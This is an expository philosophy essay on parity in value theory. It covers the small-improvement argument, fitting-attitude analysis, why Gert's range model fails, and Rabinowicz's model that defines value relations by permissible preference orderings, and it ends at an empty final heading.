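# Modelling parity as disagreement among permissible preference orderings

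## Things that are neither better, worse nor equally good

Parity is a relation that may hold between two things when neither is better than the other and yet they are not equally good. Philosophers of value disagree about whether anything stands in this relation. Most have assumed that two comparable things can stand in only three relations: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. One family of theories explains parity through preferences, holding that two things are on a par if a person may prefer either of them without making a mistake. This idea has led to a formal model that replaces the single ranking from better to worse with a set of preference rankings.

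### The small-improvement argument

Suppose someone has to choose between a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa, knows a good deal about both, and judges that neither is better. In *Value Relations* (2008), Rabinowicz adds a $100 bonus to the Australian trip. The trip with the bonus is plainly better than the same trip without it, but it does not seem better than the trip to South Africa, since $100 is too little to decide between two holidays that differ so much. If the original trips were equally good, the Australian trip with the bonus would be better than the South African trip, because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. So the original trips are not equally good.

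Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out the general form of this "small-improvement argument":

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

These comparisons must all be made in the same respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. One compares the trips as holidays, for example, or two careers as careers. The argument fails if one premise compares the trips as holidays and another compares them as bargains.

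The argument is older than the debate about parity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at a version about preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In the 1980s Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to value. Raz's example is a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and for whom a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. Raz called two things incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and he called the possibility of such a one-sided improvement the mark of incommensurability. As Rabinowicz (2009) notes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Raz allowed that two things might be incommensurable even though every conceivable improvement on one of them was also better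 than the other, so the argument gives a sufficient but not a necessary test for incommensurability.

There are two standard objections. The first is that one trip may be better, or the two may be equally good, but we cannot tell which. The second is that "better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that the trip with the bonus is better than the trip to South Africa. Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, holds that we cannot use the argument to distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability.

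Chang answers the objection from ignorance with a case in which ignorance is implausible. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. Any hidden fact about which drink tastes better to you would have to be one you could not discover by tasting them. The reply is persuasive for tastes, where you have authority over what tastes better to you, but less persuasive for careers or works of art, where nobody has that kind of authority.

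For those cases Chang has a second version of the argument, which does not rely on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. It compares two very different careers and assumes that one dollar of salary can never turn the first from worse than the second into better than it. If the first career's salary starts low enough to make it worse and rises until it is better, then at some salary in between it must be neither. If the careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would turn it from worse into better, which contradicts the assumption. At that salary, then, the first career is neither better nor worse than the second, nor equally good. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on the assumption about the dollar, which resembles the assumption that one grain of sand can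 never make the difference between a heap and no heap. Chang points out that applying the dollar assumption repeatedly, unlike the one about grains, does not lead to an absurd conclusion. She grants that the argument might still seem sound only because "better" is vague, and she argues against that possibility separately.

### Parity as a fourth relation

Even if the argument succeeds, Chang thinks it is too quick to conclude, as many philosophers would, that the two trips cannot be compared. That conclusion depends on what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, the claim that "better", "worse" and "equally good" exhaust the ways two comparable things can be related. The thesis could be false in the same way that a simpler view would be. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would call any two equally good things incomparable, because they had overlooked a relation. Chang proposes that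 the rest of us have overlooked another one, parity, which is as much a positive fact about how two things compare as equality is.

Chang still needs a reason to think that some incommensurable things are comparable, and for this she offers the chaining argument. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are incommensurable in creativity, and that a series of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, whom Chang names Talentlessi, with each sculptor slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart and Talentlessi are certainly comparable, since Mozart is more creative. Chang holds that a slight change in a single respect cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with every sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they are not equally creative, they must stand in some fourth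 relation.

The principle about slight changes has exceptions, which Chang uses to distinguish parity from incomparability. The principle holds when we compare things by balancing one respect against another, but not when a fixed rule settles the comparison. Suppose that two people's welfare can never be weighed against each other, so that one state of affairs is better than another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. A state in which the two people have welfare levels of 10 and 9 is then incomparable with one in which they have 9 and 10. If the 9 in the second state rises to 10, the second state becomes better. This slight change in one respect makes the pair comparable, yet Chang accepts that the original pair was incomparable.

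Even with this restriction, the chaining argument is open to doubt. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it relies on the vagueness of "comparable" as the paradox of the heap relies on the vagueness of "heap". Rabinowicz sees the same danger and chooses not to defend the argument, because he aims only to show that parity is conceptually possible. Even if the argument were sound, it proceeds by elimination, so it would establish that Mozart and Michelangelo stand in some further relation without explaining what that relation consists in.

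### Better as what one ought to prefer

The fitting-attitude analysis, an older theory about value in general, offers a way to fill this in. It holds that to be valuable is to be something one ought to favour. What is admirable, for example, is what one ought to admire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* traces the view to Henry Sidgwick and Franz Brentano in the late nineteenth century. A. C. Ewing gave it a classic statement in the 1940s, and T. M. Scanlon revived interest in it in 1998 with what he called the buck-passing account. The name reflects the idea that a thing's value adds no reason of its own to favour the thing. The reasons lie in its other features, such as the pleasure a holiday would bring, and to call the holiday valuable is to say that it has such features.

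The analysis has always faced two difficulties. Critics object that it gets the explanation backwards, since we ought to desire pleasure because it is good. There are also reasons for favouring a thing that have nothing to do with its value. If a demon threatens to kill you unless you value a cup of mud, you have an excellent reason to value it, but the mud is still worthless. Defenders have to exclude such reasons, usually by counting only those that come from features of the object itself, and it has proved hard to draw that line precisely.

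For comparisons, the relevant way of favouring is preference. Brentano wrote in 1889 that when we call one good better than another, we mean that "it is correct to prefer" the first for its own sake. On the analysis, x is better than y if one ought to prefer x to y, and x and y are equally good if one ought to be indifferent between them. The "ought" applies only to people acquainted with both items, so it does not require anyone to have a preference between two holidays they have never heard of.

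### Required and permissible preferences

With "ought" as the only normative word, the analysis yields the three traditional relations and then stops. About the two trips it implies that there is no preference one ought to have, and no indifference either. In a 2004 paper called *Value and Parity*, Joshua Gert supplied what was missing by adding "may" to "ought". A preference is required if every permissible state of mind includes it, and permissible if it is not one that a person ought to lack. Gert observed that we seldom regard our own preferences as the only rational ones. Two people can have the same information and the same standards, prefer different things, and both be free of error. Gert's own way of putting numbers on this idea runs into trouble, but the distinction survives without the numbers. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations*, calls it Gert's main contribution to the tradition,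 and extends it to cover incomparability as well. The result is a set of four definitions:

- x is **better** than y if one ought to prefer x to y.
- x and y are **equally good** if one ought to be indifferent between them.
- x and y are **on a par** if one may prefer x to y and one may also prefer y to x.
- x and y are **incomparable** if one may neither prefer one of them to the other nor be indifferent.

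Two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one, though this does not mean that one person may hold both preferences at once. Rabinowicz suggests that either preference can be permissible because comparing two things often involves several dimensions, and there may be more than one equally justified way of weighting them. For example, if one traveller gives more weight to beaches and another to wildlife, neither has grounds to call the other's overall preference mistaken.

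The judgements about the trips are now consistent. One ought to prefer Australia with the $100 bonus to Australia without it, since no sensible weighting counts against the extra money. One may prefer either Australian trip to South Africa, or prefer South Africa to both. Australia with the bonus remains on a par with South Africa because $100 is too little to make preferring South Africa a mistake.

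Gert's stricter definition of parity also requires that x and y stand in the same relation to every third thing, so that whatever one ought to prefer to x, one ought also to prefer to y. Rabinowicz rightly objects that this excludes the cases that made parity interesting. One ought to prefer Australia with the bonus to plain Australia, so if the two plain trips were on a par, Gert's condition would require one to prefer Australia with the bonus to plain South Africa.

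Chang argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005) that Gert's account is too broad. Gert defined "better" as "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake". But if two things are incomparable, it is also no mistake to choose either, and that may remain so after one of them improves slightly. Permissible choice alone therefore cannot distinguish parity from incomparability. The fourth definition above answers this objection by using preferences instead of choices. A person may pick one of two things because she has to pick something, without having settled the conflict between the reasons on each side. She then has a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Such a gap is required when two things are incomparable, whereas opposite preferences are permissible when they are on a par.

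Clear examples of a required gap are hard to find among things people actually choose between. It makes no sense to prefer a person to a state of affairs, or to be indifferent between them, but nobody faces that choice. Rabinowicz considers whether the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, who must decide which of her two children will live, might be as wrong to prefer one child as to be indifferent. But he wonders whether this would be a failure of rationality or of morality, and he leaves open whether such incomparability ever occurs.

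Chang does not accept any of these definitions as an account of what parity is. In her view, how two things compare is a separate question from how a rational person should respond to them, and any connection between the two needs a substantive argument. So only someone who accepts the fitting-attitude analysis, or at least grants that facts about value correspond to facts about permissible preference, can use the definitions.

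### Orderings, gaps and intersections

The informal definitions compare only two items at a time. Modelling a person's preferences among many items requires a preference ordering, which ranks items by weak preference (preference or indifference). If she weakly prefers x to y but not y to x, she prefers x. If she weakly prefers each to the other, she is indifferent between them. If she weakly prefers neither to the other, the ordering has a gap. Weak preference must be reflexive, meaning that she weakly prefers each item to itself, and transitive, meaning that if she weakly prefers x to y and y to z, she also weakly prefers x to z. An ordering without gaps is complete.

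Here are the orderings of three imaginary travellers over three items: Australia, Australia with the $100 bonus, and South Africa.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia with bonus, Australia | prefers the bonus | prefers the bonus | prefers the bonus |
| Australia with bonus, South Africa | prefers Australia with bonus | prefers South Africa | gap |
| Australia, South Africa | prefers Australia | prefers South Africa | gap |

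Ana's and Ben's orderings are complete, but Cleo's is not. Cleo cannot be indifferent between Australia and South Africa, because transitivity would then commit her to preferring Australia with the bonus to South Africa, and she has no such preference. This is the small-improvement argument again, applied to one person's preferences.

The intersection of a set of orderings is what all of them agree on. Ana, Ben and Cleo agree only in preferring Australia with the bonus to Australia without it. If theirs are the only permissible orderings, that preference is required, so the trip with the bonus is better than the trip without it. This is the only pair in the example in which one trip is better than the other. The result is a partial order, a single ranking by betterness that may leave some pairs unranked. South Africa is on a par with both Australian trips because Ana and Ben have opposite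 preferences and both are permissible.

Now suppose that Cleo's ordering is the only permissible one. Australia with the bonus is still better than Australia without it, and this is still the only case in which one trip is better than another, so the partial order has not changed. But South Africa is now incomparable with both Australian trips, because the only permissible ordering leaves it unranked against them. A set of orderings distinguishes this situation from the previous one, but whoever uses one has to explain what makes a preference permissible. A single partial order is simpler, and it may be enough for anyone who only wants to know what is better than what.

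## Why a range of permissible strengths for each item fails

Gert's own model of permissible preference is simpler than a set of orderings. It gives each item a range of numbers representing how strongly a person may favour it. Standard decision theory measures an option's value by a single number, so either one of two options is better or they are equal. Ranges can also overlap, which seems to leave room for parity. Even Chang, who rejects Gert's model, finds this way of representing value attractive, since a single number hardly seems adequate to represent the beauty of a vase.

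### One range for each item

Write min(x) for the weakest permissible strength of preference for x, and max(x) for the strongest. Gert compares items by what he calls the Range Rule:

- x is better than y if and only if min(x) > max(y).

The model also depends on the assumption that if one strength is permissible for x and another for y, then a person may have both at once. Rabinowicz finds this assumption implicit in Gert's discussion.

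Suppose the range for x runs from 10 to 40 and the range for y from 5 to 30. A person may favour both with strength 20, and so be indifferent between them. She may favour x with strength 30 and y with strength 10, and so prefer x. Or she may favour x with strength 10 and y with strength 30, and so prefer y. Since either preference is permissible, x and y are on a par. Now suppose the range for y runs only from 5 to 9. The weakest permissible preference for x, at 10, is stronger than the strongest for y, at 9, so every permissible combination ranks x above y, and x is better.

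Rabinowicz points out that the numbers only need to show which of two strengths is greater. The objections to the model therefore do not depend on whether anyone can measure preferences precisely.

Gert designed the model for small improvements, and it handles a single one well. His example compares the itch of poison ivy with the pain of having a tooth filled. A day of itching is better than a week of it, but neither seems better or worse than the filling. The trips have the same structure. If plain Australia has the range 10 to 20, Australia with the $100 bonus has 21 to 31, and South Africa has 5 to 40, then Australia is better with the bonus than without it, and both of its ranges overlap with South Africa's, as they should.

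### Two trips and two bonuses

The ranges give the wrong result when the South African trip gets a $100 bonus too. South Africa with the bonus is better than South Africa without it, so its range has to start above 40. That puts it entirely above the range for Australia, so the Range Rule makes South Africa with the bonus better than Australia without one. But if $100 is too little to make Australia better than South Africa, it should also be too little to make South Africa better than Australia.

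Rabinowicz proves that choosing different numbers does not help. Let x and y be the plain trips, and x+ and y+ the same trips with the bonus.

1. Since x+ is better than x, min(x+) > max(x).
2. Since y+ is better than y, min(y+) > max(y).
3. Either max(x) ≥ max(y) or max(y) ≥ max(x).
4. If max(x) ≥ max(y), then min(x+) > max(y), so x+ is better than y.
5. If max(y) ≥ max(x), then min(y+) > max(x), so y+ is better than x.

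Whatever the ranges, at least one of the bonus trips is better than the other plain trip.

A transitive and asymmetric relation is called an interval order if, whenever x+ is better than x and y+ is better than y, either x+ is better than y or y+ is better than x. Rabinowicz cites a standard result from Peter Fishburn's work on utility theory that, for any countable collection of items, the interval orders are exactly the relations that ranges can represent under the Range Rule. So Gert's model works only where betterness is an interval order, but betterness among the four trips is not one. Rabinowicz learned this kind of counterexample from the Swedish philosopher Sven Danielsson in the 1970s, long before Gert proposed his model.

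Chang's 2005 reply to Gert contains a closely related proof. If two items' ranges overlap, one of them has a range that reaches at least as high as the other's. An improved version of that item needs a range entirely above the item's own, which therefore also lies entirely above the other item's. So the item cannot improve even slightly without becoming better than the other. But Gert holds that when two things are on a par, choosing either may still be no mistake after one improves slightly.

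The Range Rule's condition for betterness is too strict. The trip with the bonus is better even though someone lukewarm about Australia may favour it less strongly than an enthusiast favours the trip without the bonus. It is better as long as each person ought to favour it more than she herself favours the trip without the bonus. Rabinowicz (2015), in *From Values to Probabilities*, argues that the rule fails because a separate range for each item cannot express a connection between one person's attitudes to two items.

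Gert defended his model by pointing to similar models of imprecise probability, but these have the same fault. Suppose that any probability between 0.3 and 0.6 is reasonable for a proposition A, and let C be the proposition that the next roll of a fair die will not be a six. If the roll has no bearing on A, the probability that A and C are both true is five sixths of the probability of A, so it can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5. On every reasonable assignment, A is more probable than the conjunction of A and C. But the two ranges overlap, so a probabilistic version of the Range Rule does not count A as more probable.

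### Equal goodness and incomparability

Two items are equally good only if indifference between them is required. On Gert's model, indifference is required only if both items have the same range and that range is a single point. If both ranges ran from 10 to 40, a person could favour the first item with strength 40 and the second with strength 10, and so permissibly prefer the first. Gert accepts that equal goodness is rare on his model.

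Chang thinks the problem is worse. She argues that if a range has any length at all, the Range Rule implies that an item is not even as good as itself. Rabinowicz replies that nobody can favour one item with two different strengths at the same time, so everyone must be indifferent between an item and itself. But this reply does not answer another version of Chang's argument, about an item and its twin. Suppose a travel agent offers two bookings of the Australian trip that are alike in every respect. They are surely equally good, but because they are two items, the model allows a person to favour one with strength 40 and the other with strength 10.

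The twin bookings, which have the same range, are a problem for any rule that compares items by their ranges alone. If the South African trip also had that range, the rule would imply the same relation between South Africa and the first booking as between the two bookings. But South Africa is on a par with the first booking, whereas the second booking is exactly as good as the first.

Incomparability is also hard to represent in Gert's model. If two items each have at least one permissible strength, a person may adopt one strength for each, and she will then either prefer one item or be indifferent. So two items can be incomparable only if one of them has no permissible strengths. But that item would then be incomparable with everything. Suppose that in *Sophie's Choice* saving one child is incomparable with saving the other. On Gert's model, saving one of the children would also be incomparable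 with saving neither, which is absurd.

Rabinowicz allows that Gert could restrict the model to items that are all comparable. Clear examples of incomparability are rare, so this would be no great loss. But the restriction would not deal with the four trips, which are ordinary options and need not involve any incomparability.

### Comparing both ends of the ranges

A natural repair is to let the range for a better item overlap with the range for a worse one, as long as it is higher at both ends. Rabinowicz calls this the Weakened Range Rule:

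- x is better than y if and only if max(x) > max(y) and min(x) > min(y).

Assigning each item a range of strengths handles the four trips. Plain Australia could have the range 10 to 30, Australia with the bonus 11 to 31, plain South Africa 5 to 40, and South Africa with the bonus 6 to 41. Each trip is then better with the bonus than without it. Australia with the bonus is not better than plain South Africa, because the top of its range is 31, which is less than 40. South Africa with the bonus is not better than plain Australia, because the bottom of its range is 6, which is less than 10.

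But under this repair, a person may still combine any permissible strength for one item with any permissible strength for another. She may therefore favour plain Australia with strength 30 and Australia plus the bonus with strength 11. She then permissibly prefers the worse trip, so "better" no longer means "ought to be preferred". To avoid this, one would have to forbid combining a strong preference for the worse trip with a weak preference for the better one, but separate ranges do not specify which combinations are permissible.

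Someone who wanted the ranges only as a record of what is better than what might not mind. But the weakened rule fails at this task too, once there are six items. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, constructs the example from three good-making features, each of which varies slightly from item to item. Here the features are beaches, wildlife and money:

| Trip | Beaches | Wildlife | Bonus | Better than |
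|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | good | good | none | x and y |
| x | slightly worse | good | none | none of the others |
| x+ | slightly worse | good | $100 | x and u |
| y | good | slightly worse | none | none of the others |
| y+ | good | slightly worse | $100 | y and u |
| u | slightly worse | slightly worse | $100 | none of the others |

One trip is better than another if it is ahead on at least one feature and behind on none. If it is ahead on one feature and behind on another, we assume neither trip is better, because nothing determines whether the small gain makes up for the small loss.

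No assignment of ranges produces this pattern under the weakened rule. Among x, y and u, one trip has the highest upper end and one, possibly the same one, has the highest lower end, allowing for ties. Any trip better than these must be higher than all three at both ends, and therefore better than all three. But for any two of x, y and u, the table contains a trip that is better than those two and not better than the third.

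### The dimension of an order

The weakened rule fails because it can represent only those patterns of betterness that two rankings can produce. Each range has an upper and a lower end, so a set of ranges gives two rankings of the items, one by upper ends and one by lower ends. Under the weakened rule, one item is better than another exactly when it is ahead in both rankings.

The mathematical concept of dimension makes this precise. A linear extension of a betterness relation is a ranking that keeps every better item above every worse one and also ranks every pair of items that the relation leaves unranked. The dimension of the relation is the smallest number of linear extensions whose intersection is exactly that relation.

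The ordering of the four trips has dimension two. One extension ranks them x+, x, y+, y from best to worst, and the other ranks them y+, y, x+, x. Both rank each trip with the bonus above the same trip without it, and they rank every other pair in opposite orders.

The six trips have dimension three. Since x+ is not better than y, some extension must put y above x+. Likewise, some extension must put u above z, and some extension must put x above y+. No single extension can do two of these. Suppose that one puts y above x+ and u above z. Since x+ is better than u, and z is better than y, it would have to run y, x+, u, z and then y again, which is impossible. The other two pairs lead to similar circles. So at least three extensions are needed, and Rabinowicz's orderings of these items show that three are enough.

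Under the weakened rule, ranges can represent every relation of dimension one or two, and none of higher dimension. This follows from a theorem that Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller proved in 1941. Gert's original rule can represent some relations that the weakened rule cannot, because some interval orders have a dimension above two, even though it fails for the four trips.

### Chang's search for a better rule

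Chang asks whether any other way of comparing ranges would do better. She assumes that an item whose range lies entirely above another's is better, that items are equally good only if their ranges coincide, and that turning a diagram of two ranges upside down turns "better" into "worse". She also assumes that betterness is transitive, that parity is symmetric, that no two of the four relations hold together, and that either of two items on a par can improve slightly without becoming better than the other. Her proof that only one rule satisfies these assumptions goes roughly as follows.

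1. If one range lies strictly inside another, the two items are on a par. Turning the diagram upside down leaves the same range inside, so if the item with the inner range were better, it would also have to be worse.
2. If one range is higher at one end and no lower at the other, its item is not worse. Otherwise a chain of such pairs would lead, by transitivity, to an item that was worse than another although its range lay entirely above the other's.
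3. Suppose that two ranges share one end and that their items are on a par. Any improvement on the item with the higher range would then have to raise both ends, and this would make it better than the other item. That contradicts the assumption about slight improvements, so the item with the higher range must already be better.
4. It follows by transitivity that an item is also better if its range is higher at both ends, since one can raise first one end and then the other.

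Chang calls the result the Pareto Interval Rule. Unlike the weakened rule, it also counts an item as better if its range is higher at one end and equal at the other.

Chang then argues that this rule is unacceptable as well. If three items are on a par with one another, their ranges must be nested, for example 0 to 100, 20 to 80 and 40 to 60. The range of anything better than both the widest-ranged and the narrowest-ranged item must have a top of at least 100 and a bottom of at least 40, so that thing is also better than the middle item. Chang calls this "pair dictatorship", because anything better than those two items must be better than the third. Her counterexample concerns the tastes of apple, orange and pineapple juice. A cocktail of any two might taste better than either of them without tasting better than the third. This is the same pattern as the six trips, with x, y and u as the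 juices and z, x+ and y+ as the cocktails.

Her argument does not mention preferences, so it also applies to those who reject the fitting-attitude analysis and use ranges to represent value directly. It does assume that items with coinciding ranges are equally good. Giving up this assumption would not save the ranges, though it might seem doubtful because two very different things could happen to have the same range. If items with coinciding ranges were on a par, the twin bookings would be on a par too, when they are plainly equally good.

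### Strengths for all items together

In *How It All Relates* (2017), Andersson concludes that no two things are really on a par, but he finds Gert's distinction between required and permissible preference promising, despite serious flaws in the analysis. Gert proposed an improved interval model in *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement* (2015). However, if two ranges alone still determine how two items compare, any such model cannot distinguish a twin booking from a different trip with the same range. If the model also restricts which strengths may go together, it can avoid the objections about the trips and the bookings, but then the permitted combinations of strengths determine how the items compare, and the ranges only summarise those combinations.

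The travellers Ana and Ben show how much such a summary leaves out. Suppose Australia scores 100 for beaches and 0 for wildlife, while South Africa scores 0 and 100. Ana weights beaches at 70 per cent and wildlife at 30 per cent, and Ben does the reverse. For both of them, the $100 bonus adds one point.

| | Australia | Australia with bonus | South Africa | South Africa with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
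| Ana | 70 | 71 | 30 | 31 |
| Ben | 30 | 31 | 70 | 71 |
| Range | 30 to 70 | 31 to 71 | 30 to 70 | 31 to 71 |

Both travellers prefer each trip with the bonus to the same trip without it, but they disagree about the two countries. If both rows are permissible, the model gives the correct value relations. A duplicate booking of the Australian trip would also cause no problem, because each traveller would give it the same number as the original. The ranges lose this information because they don't record which numbers belong to the same traveller. Using only the bottom row, someone could combine Ana's 70 for plain Australia with Ben's 31 for Australia with the bonus. This would produce a preference for the worse trip, which neither traveller has and no weighting of beaches against wildlife could justify.

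Rabinowicz calls Gert's model too "atomistic" for this reason. He proposes specifying permissible preferences for all the items together, so that a whole row is either permissible or not. Ana's row then determines her preferences only through the order of its entries, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. No row of numbers can represent the preferences of someone with a preferential gap, because for any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal.

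## Defining value relations by a class of permissible orderings

Rabinowicz's 2008 model replaces numbers with preference orderings because numbers cannot represent preferential gaps. The model consists of the items being compared and the class K of all permissible preference orderings of those items. How two items compare in value depends only on how the orderings in K rank them.

### The conditions on K

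K has to meet two conditions:

- K is not empty, so at least one ordering of the items is permissible.
- In every ordering in K, weak preference is transitive and reflexive.

The orderings need not be complete, so they may leave some pairs of items unranked. The model also does not assume that anyone can measure how strongly a person prefers one item to another.

For any two items x and y, an ordering does exactly one of four things. It ranks x above y, ranks y above x, ties them (which represents indifference), or leaves a gap between them. The definitions of the value relations are then as follows:

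- x is **better** than y if every ordering in K ranks x above y.
- x and y are **equally good** if every ordering in K ties them.
- x and y are **on a par** if some ordering in K ranks x above y and another ranks y above x.
- x and y are **incomparable** if every ordering in K leaves a gap between them.
- x and y are **weakly incomparable** if at least one ordering in K leaves a gap between them.
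- x and y are **fully comparable** if no ordering in K leaves a gap between them.
- x and y are **fully on a par** if they are on a par and fully comparable.

Two items can be both on a par and weakly incomparable, since it may be permissible to prefer either one and also permissible to have no attitude. Rabinowicz suggests that Mozart and Michelangelo may be such a pair. He reserves "incomparable" for pairs on which having no attitude is required, by analogy with words like "undesirable". We call something undesirable only if desiring it would be a mistake, not just because a person may fail to desire it.

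Rabinowicz admits that these definitions restate the informal ones. He thinks they should, because a formal model that settled questions the analysis had left open would settle them arbitrarily. The two conditions on K are more contentious. By requiring K to have a member, he rules out cases in which every attitude to a pair of items is a mistake, including having no attitude. A philosopher who believes in dilemmas where everything is forbidden might object. But the definitions need the condition, because if K were empty, every ordering in K would trivially rank x above y, and every ordering in K would also rank y above x, so each item would be better than the other.

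### Two examples

Suppose we compare Mozart and Michelangelo as artists, together with Mozart+, an imaginary Mozart who lived a little longer and wrote another Requiem and a couple more operas. Rabinowicz assumes for simplicity that only three orderings are permissible, none of which has gaps:

| Place | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Mozart+ | Michelangelo | Mozart+ |
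| Middle | Mozart | Mozart+ | Mozart and Michelangelo, tied |
| Bottom | Michelangelo | Mozart | |

Mozart+ is above Mozart in all three columns, so he is the better artist. Mozart is above Michelangelo in ordering 1 and below him in ordering 2, so they are on a par. Mozart+ and Michelangelo are on a par for the same reason. The small improvement makes Mozart+ better than Mozart but not better than Michelangelo, a possibility the small-improvement argument relies on. Parity is also not transitive, because Mozart is on a par with Michelangelo, and Michelangelo with Mozart+, but Mozart is worse than Mozart+.

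The six-trip counterexample to the weakened range rule is a harder test. Trip z is good on both beaches and wildlife, x is slightly worse on beaches, y is slightly worse on wildlife, and u is slightly worse on both but includes the $100 bonus. Trips x+ and y+ are x and y with the bonus added. Rabinowicz gives three orderings that produce the right pattern of betterness. One can derive them by imagining three travellers who award points for good wildlife, good beaches and the bonus, in that order. The wildlife lover awards 4, 1 and 2 points, the beach lover 1, 4 and 2, and the bargain hunter 1, 1 and 3.

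| Trip | Wildlife lover | Beach lover | Bargain hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| x+ | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| z | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| x | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| y+ | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| u | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| y | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The points serve only to generate the three orderings. Suppose K contains these three and no others. Here are some of the pairs:

- **z and x:** All three travellers prefer z, so z is better.
- **x+ and u:** All three prefer x+, so x+ is better, although the bargain hunter prefers it by only one point.
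- **z and x+:** The wildlife lover prefers x+ and the beach lover prefers z, so they are on a par.
- **x and y:** The wildlife lover prefers x, the beach lover prefers y, and the bargain hunter is indifferent. These trips are also on a par.
- **z and u:** The wildlife lover and the beach lover both prefer z, but the bargain hunter prefers u, so they are on a par.

In six of the fifteen pairs of trips, one trip is better than the other, and in the remaining nine the two are on a par. Without the bargain hunter, z would be better than u, which would not fit the pattern. Ranges amount to only two rankings, but K can contain as many orderings as are needed to produce a pattern.

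### What the conditions imply

The model also makes it possible to prove things about value relations from the conditions on preferences. Here is a proof that betterness is transitive:

1. Suppose that x is better than y and y is better than z, and take any ordering in K.
2. That ordering ranks x above y and y above z. Since weak preference is transitive, x is weakly preferred to z in it.
3. If z were also weakly preferred to x, then, because x is weakly preferred to y, z would be weakly preferred to y. But the ordering ranks y above z, so this is impossible.
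4. The ordering therefore ranks x above z. Since this holds for any ordering in K, x is better than z.

Another result concerns equally good items. If x and y are equally good, then each of them stands in the same relation to any third item z:

1. Take any ordering in K. It ties x and y, so each is weakly preferred to the other.
2. If z is weakly preferred to x, then by transitivity z is weakly preferred to y. If x is weakly preferred to z, then so is y. The same holds with x and y exchanged.
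3. The ordering therefore treats z and x exactly as it treats z and y. If it ranks z above x, it also ranks z above y, and if it leaves a gap between z and x, it leaves one between z and y.
4. Since this holds for every ordering in K, the same attitudes are permissible towards z and x as towards z and y.

Anything better than one of two equally good things is therefore better than the other. This principle was an unargued premise of the small-improvement argument, but here it follows from the structure of preferences.

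The converse of the second result fails. Suppose that K contains only two orderings, which from top to bottom are x, y, z and y, x, z. Both x and y are better than z, the only other item, so they stand in the same relations to everything else. Yet x and y are on a par, not equally good.

These proofs have a weakness, which Rabinowicz (2009) concedes in *Values Compared*. The transitivity of betterness seems to follow from the meaning of "better", but in the model it depends on a requirement that preferences be transitive, which a person could violate. Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value Relations Revisited*, keeps K but changes the account of preference behind it, partly to remove this weakness.

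### Why the orderings need gaps

Two items are incomparable only if every ordering in K has a gap between them. This could not happen if the orderings were complete, since each would then rank one item above the other or tie them. If K contained only one ordering, no two items could be on a par, because parity requires orderings with opposite preferences. A model therefore needs several orderings, with gaps in them, to represent the two relations as distinct.

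Earlier models that use several orderings lack the gaps. Rabinowicz traces the technique to the economist Amartya Sen's *On Economic Inequality* (1973). Sen's "intersection approach" starts with a class of value orderings, each reflecting a particular value commitment or aspect of the items. One item is definitely better than another if it ranks higher in every ordering. For example, one might say that income is definitely more equal in one country than in another if every reasonable measure of inequality ranks them that way.

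Sen constructs one value ordering out of others, whereas Rabinowicz constructs betterness out of preferences. Sen does not offer his construction as an analysis of what "better" means. His orderings are also complete, so a pair can be unranked in the result only if the orderings disagree about it. Sen discusses incomplete preferences in other work but does not suggest intersecting a set of them, so his approach has no separate place for pairs that nobody ought to rank.

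Chang also presents a model of this kind in *Making Comparisons Count* (2002). She represents each legitimate way of understanding the covering consideration by a utility function, which gives every item a number on a common scale. To compare two items, she subtracts the second item's number from the first's under each function. If the difference is always positive, the first item is better. If it is always zero, the items are equally good. If neither item is better and they are not equally good, they are on a par.

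The numbers for Ana and Ben can serve as two such functions. Ana gives Australia 70 and South Africa 30, while Ben gives them 30 and 70. Australia's number minus South Africa's is 40 for Ana and −40 for Ben, so the two trips are on a par. The difference between Australia with and without the bonus is 1 for both, so the trip with the bonus is better. Chang describes this as an interval model, but each interval belongs to a pair of items and contains the differences between them, so the model avoids the trouble with Gert's ranges.

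Rabinowicz agrees that Chang's model resembles his own, but he does not assume a common scale, or any scale at all. Chang's utility functions also do not allow gaps, so they cannot represent incomparability.

His main objection is that the functions in Chang's model are evaluations. If two artists are on a par, one legitimate function evaluates the first as better and another evaluates the second as better. But neither artist is better, so both evaluations are incorrect, and it is hard to see how an incorrect evaluation could be legitimate. Opposite preferences do not raise this problem as long as preferring something is not the same as judging it better.

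Chang could reply that each function reflects a different aspect of the items. One function might rank cars by speed and another by comfort, and both rankings could be correct. But her rule makes one car better than another only if all the functions rank it higher. A slightly slower car could then never be better, however much more comfortable it was. Rabinowicz avoids this result because each ordering in K is an all-things-considered preference ordering, in which a person has already weighed speed against comfort.

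### Can betterness alone define parity?

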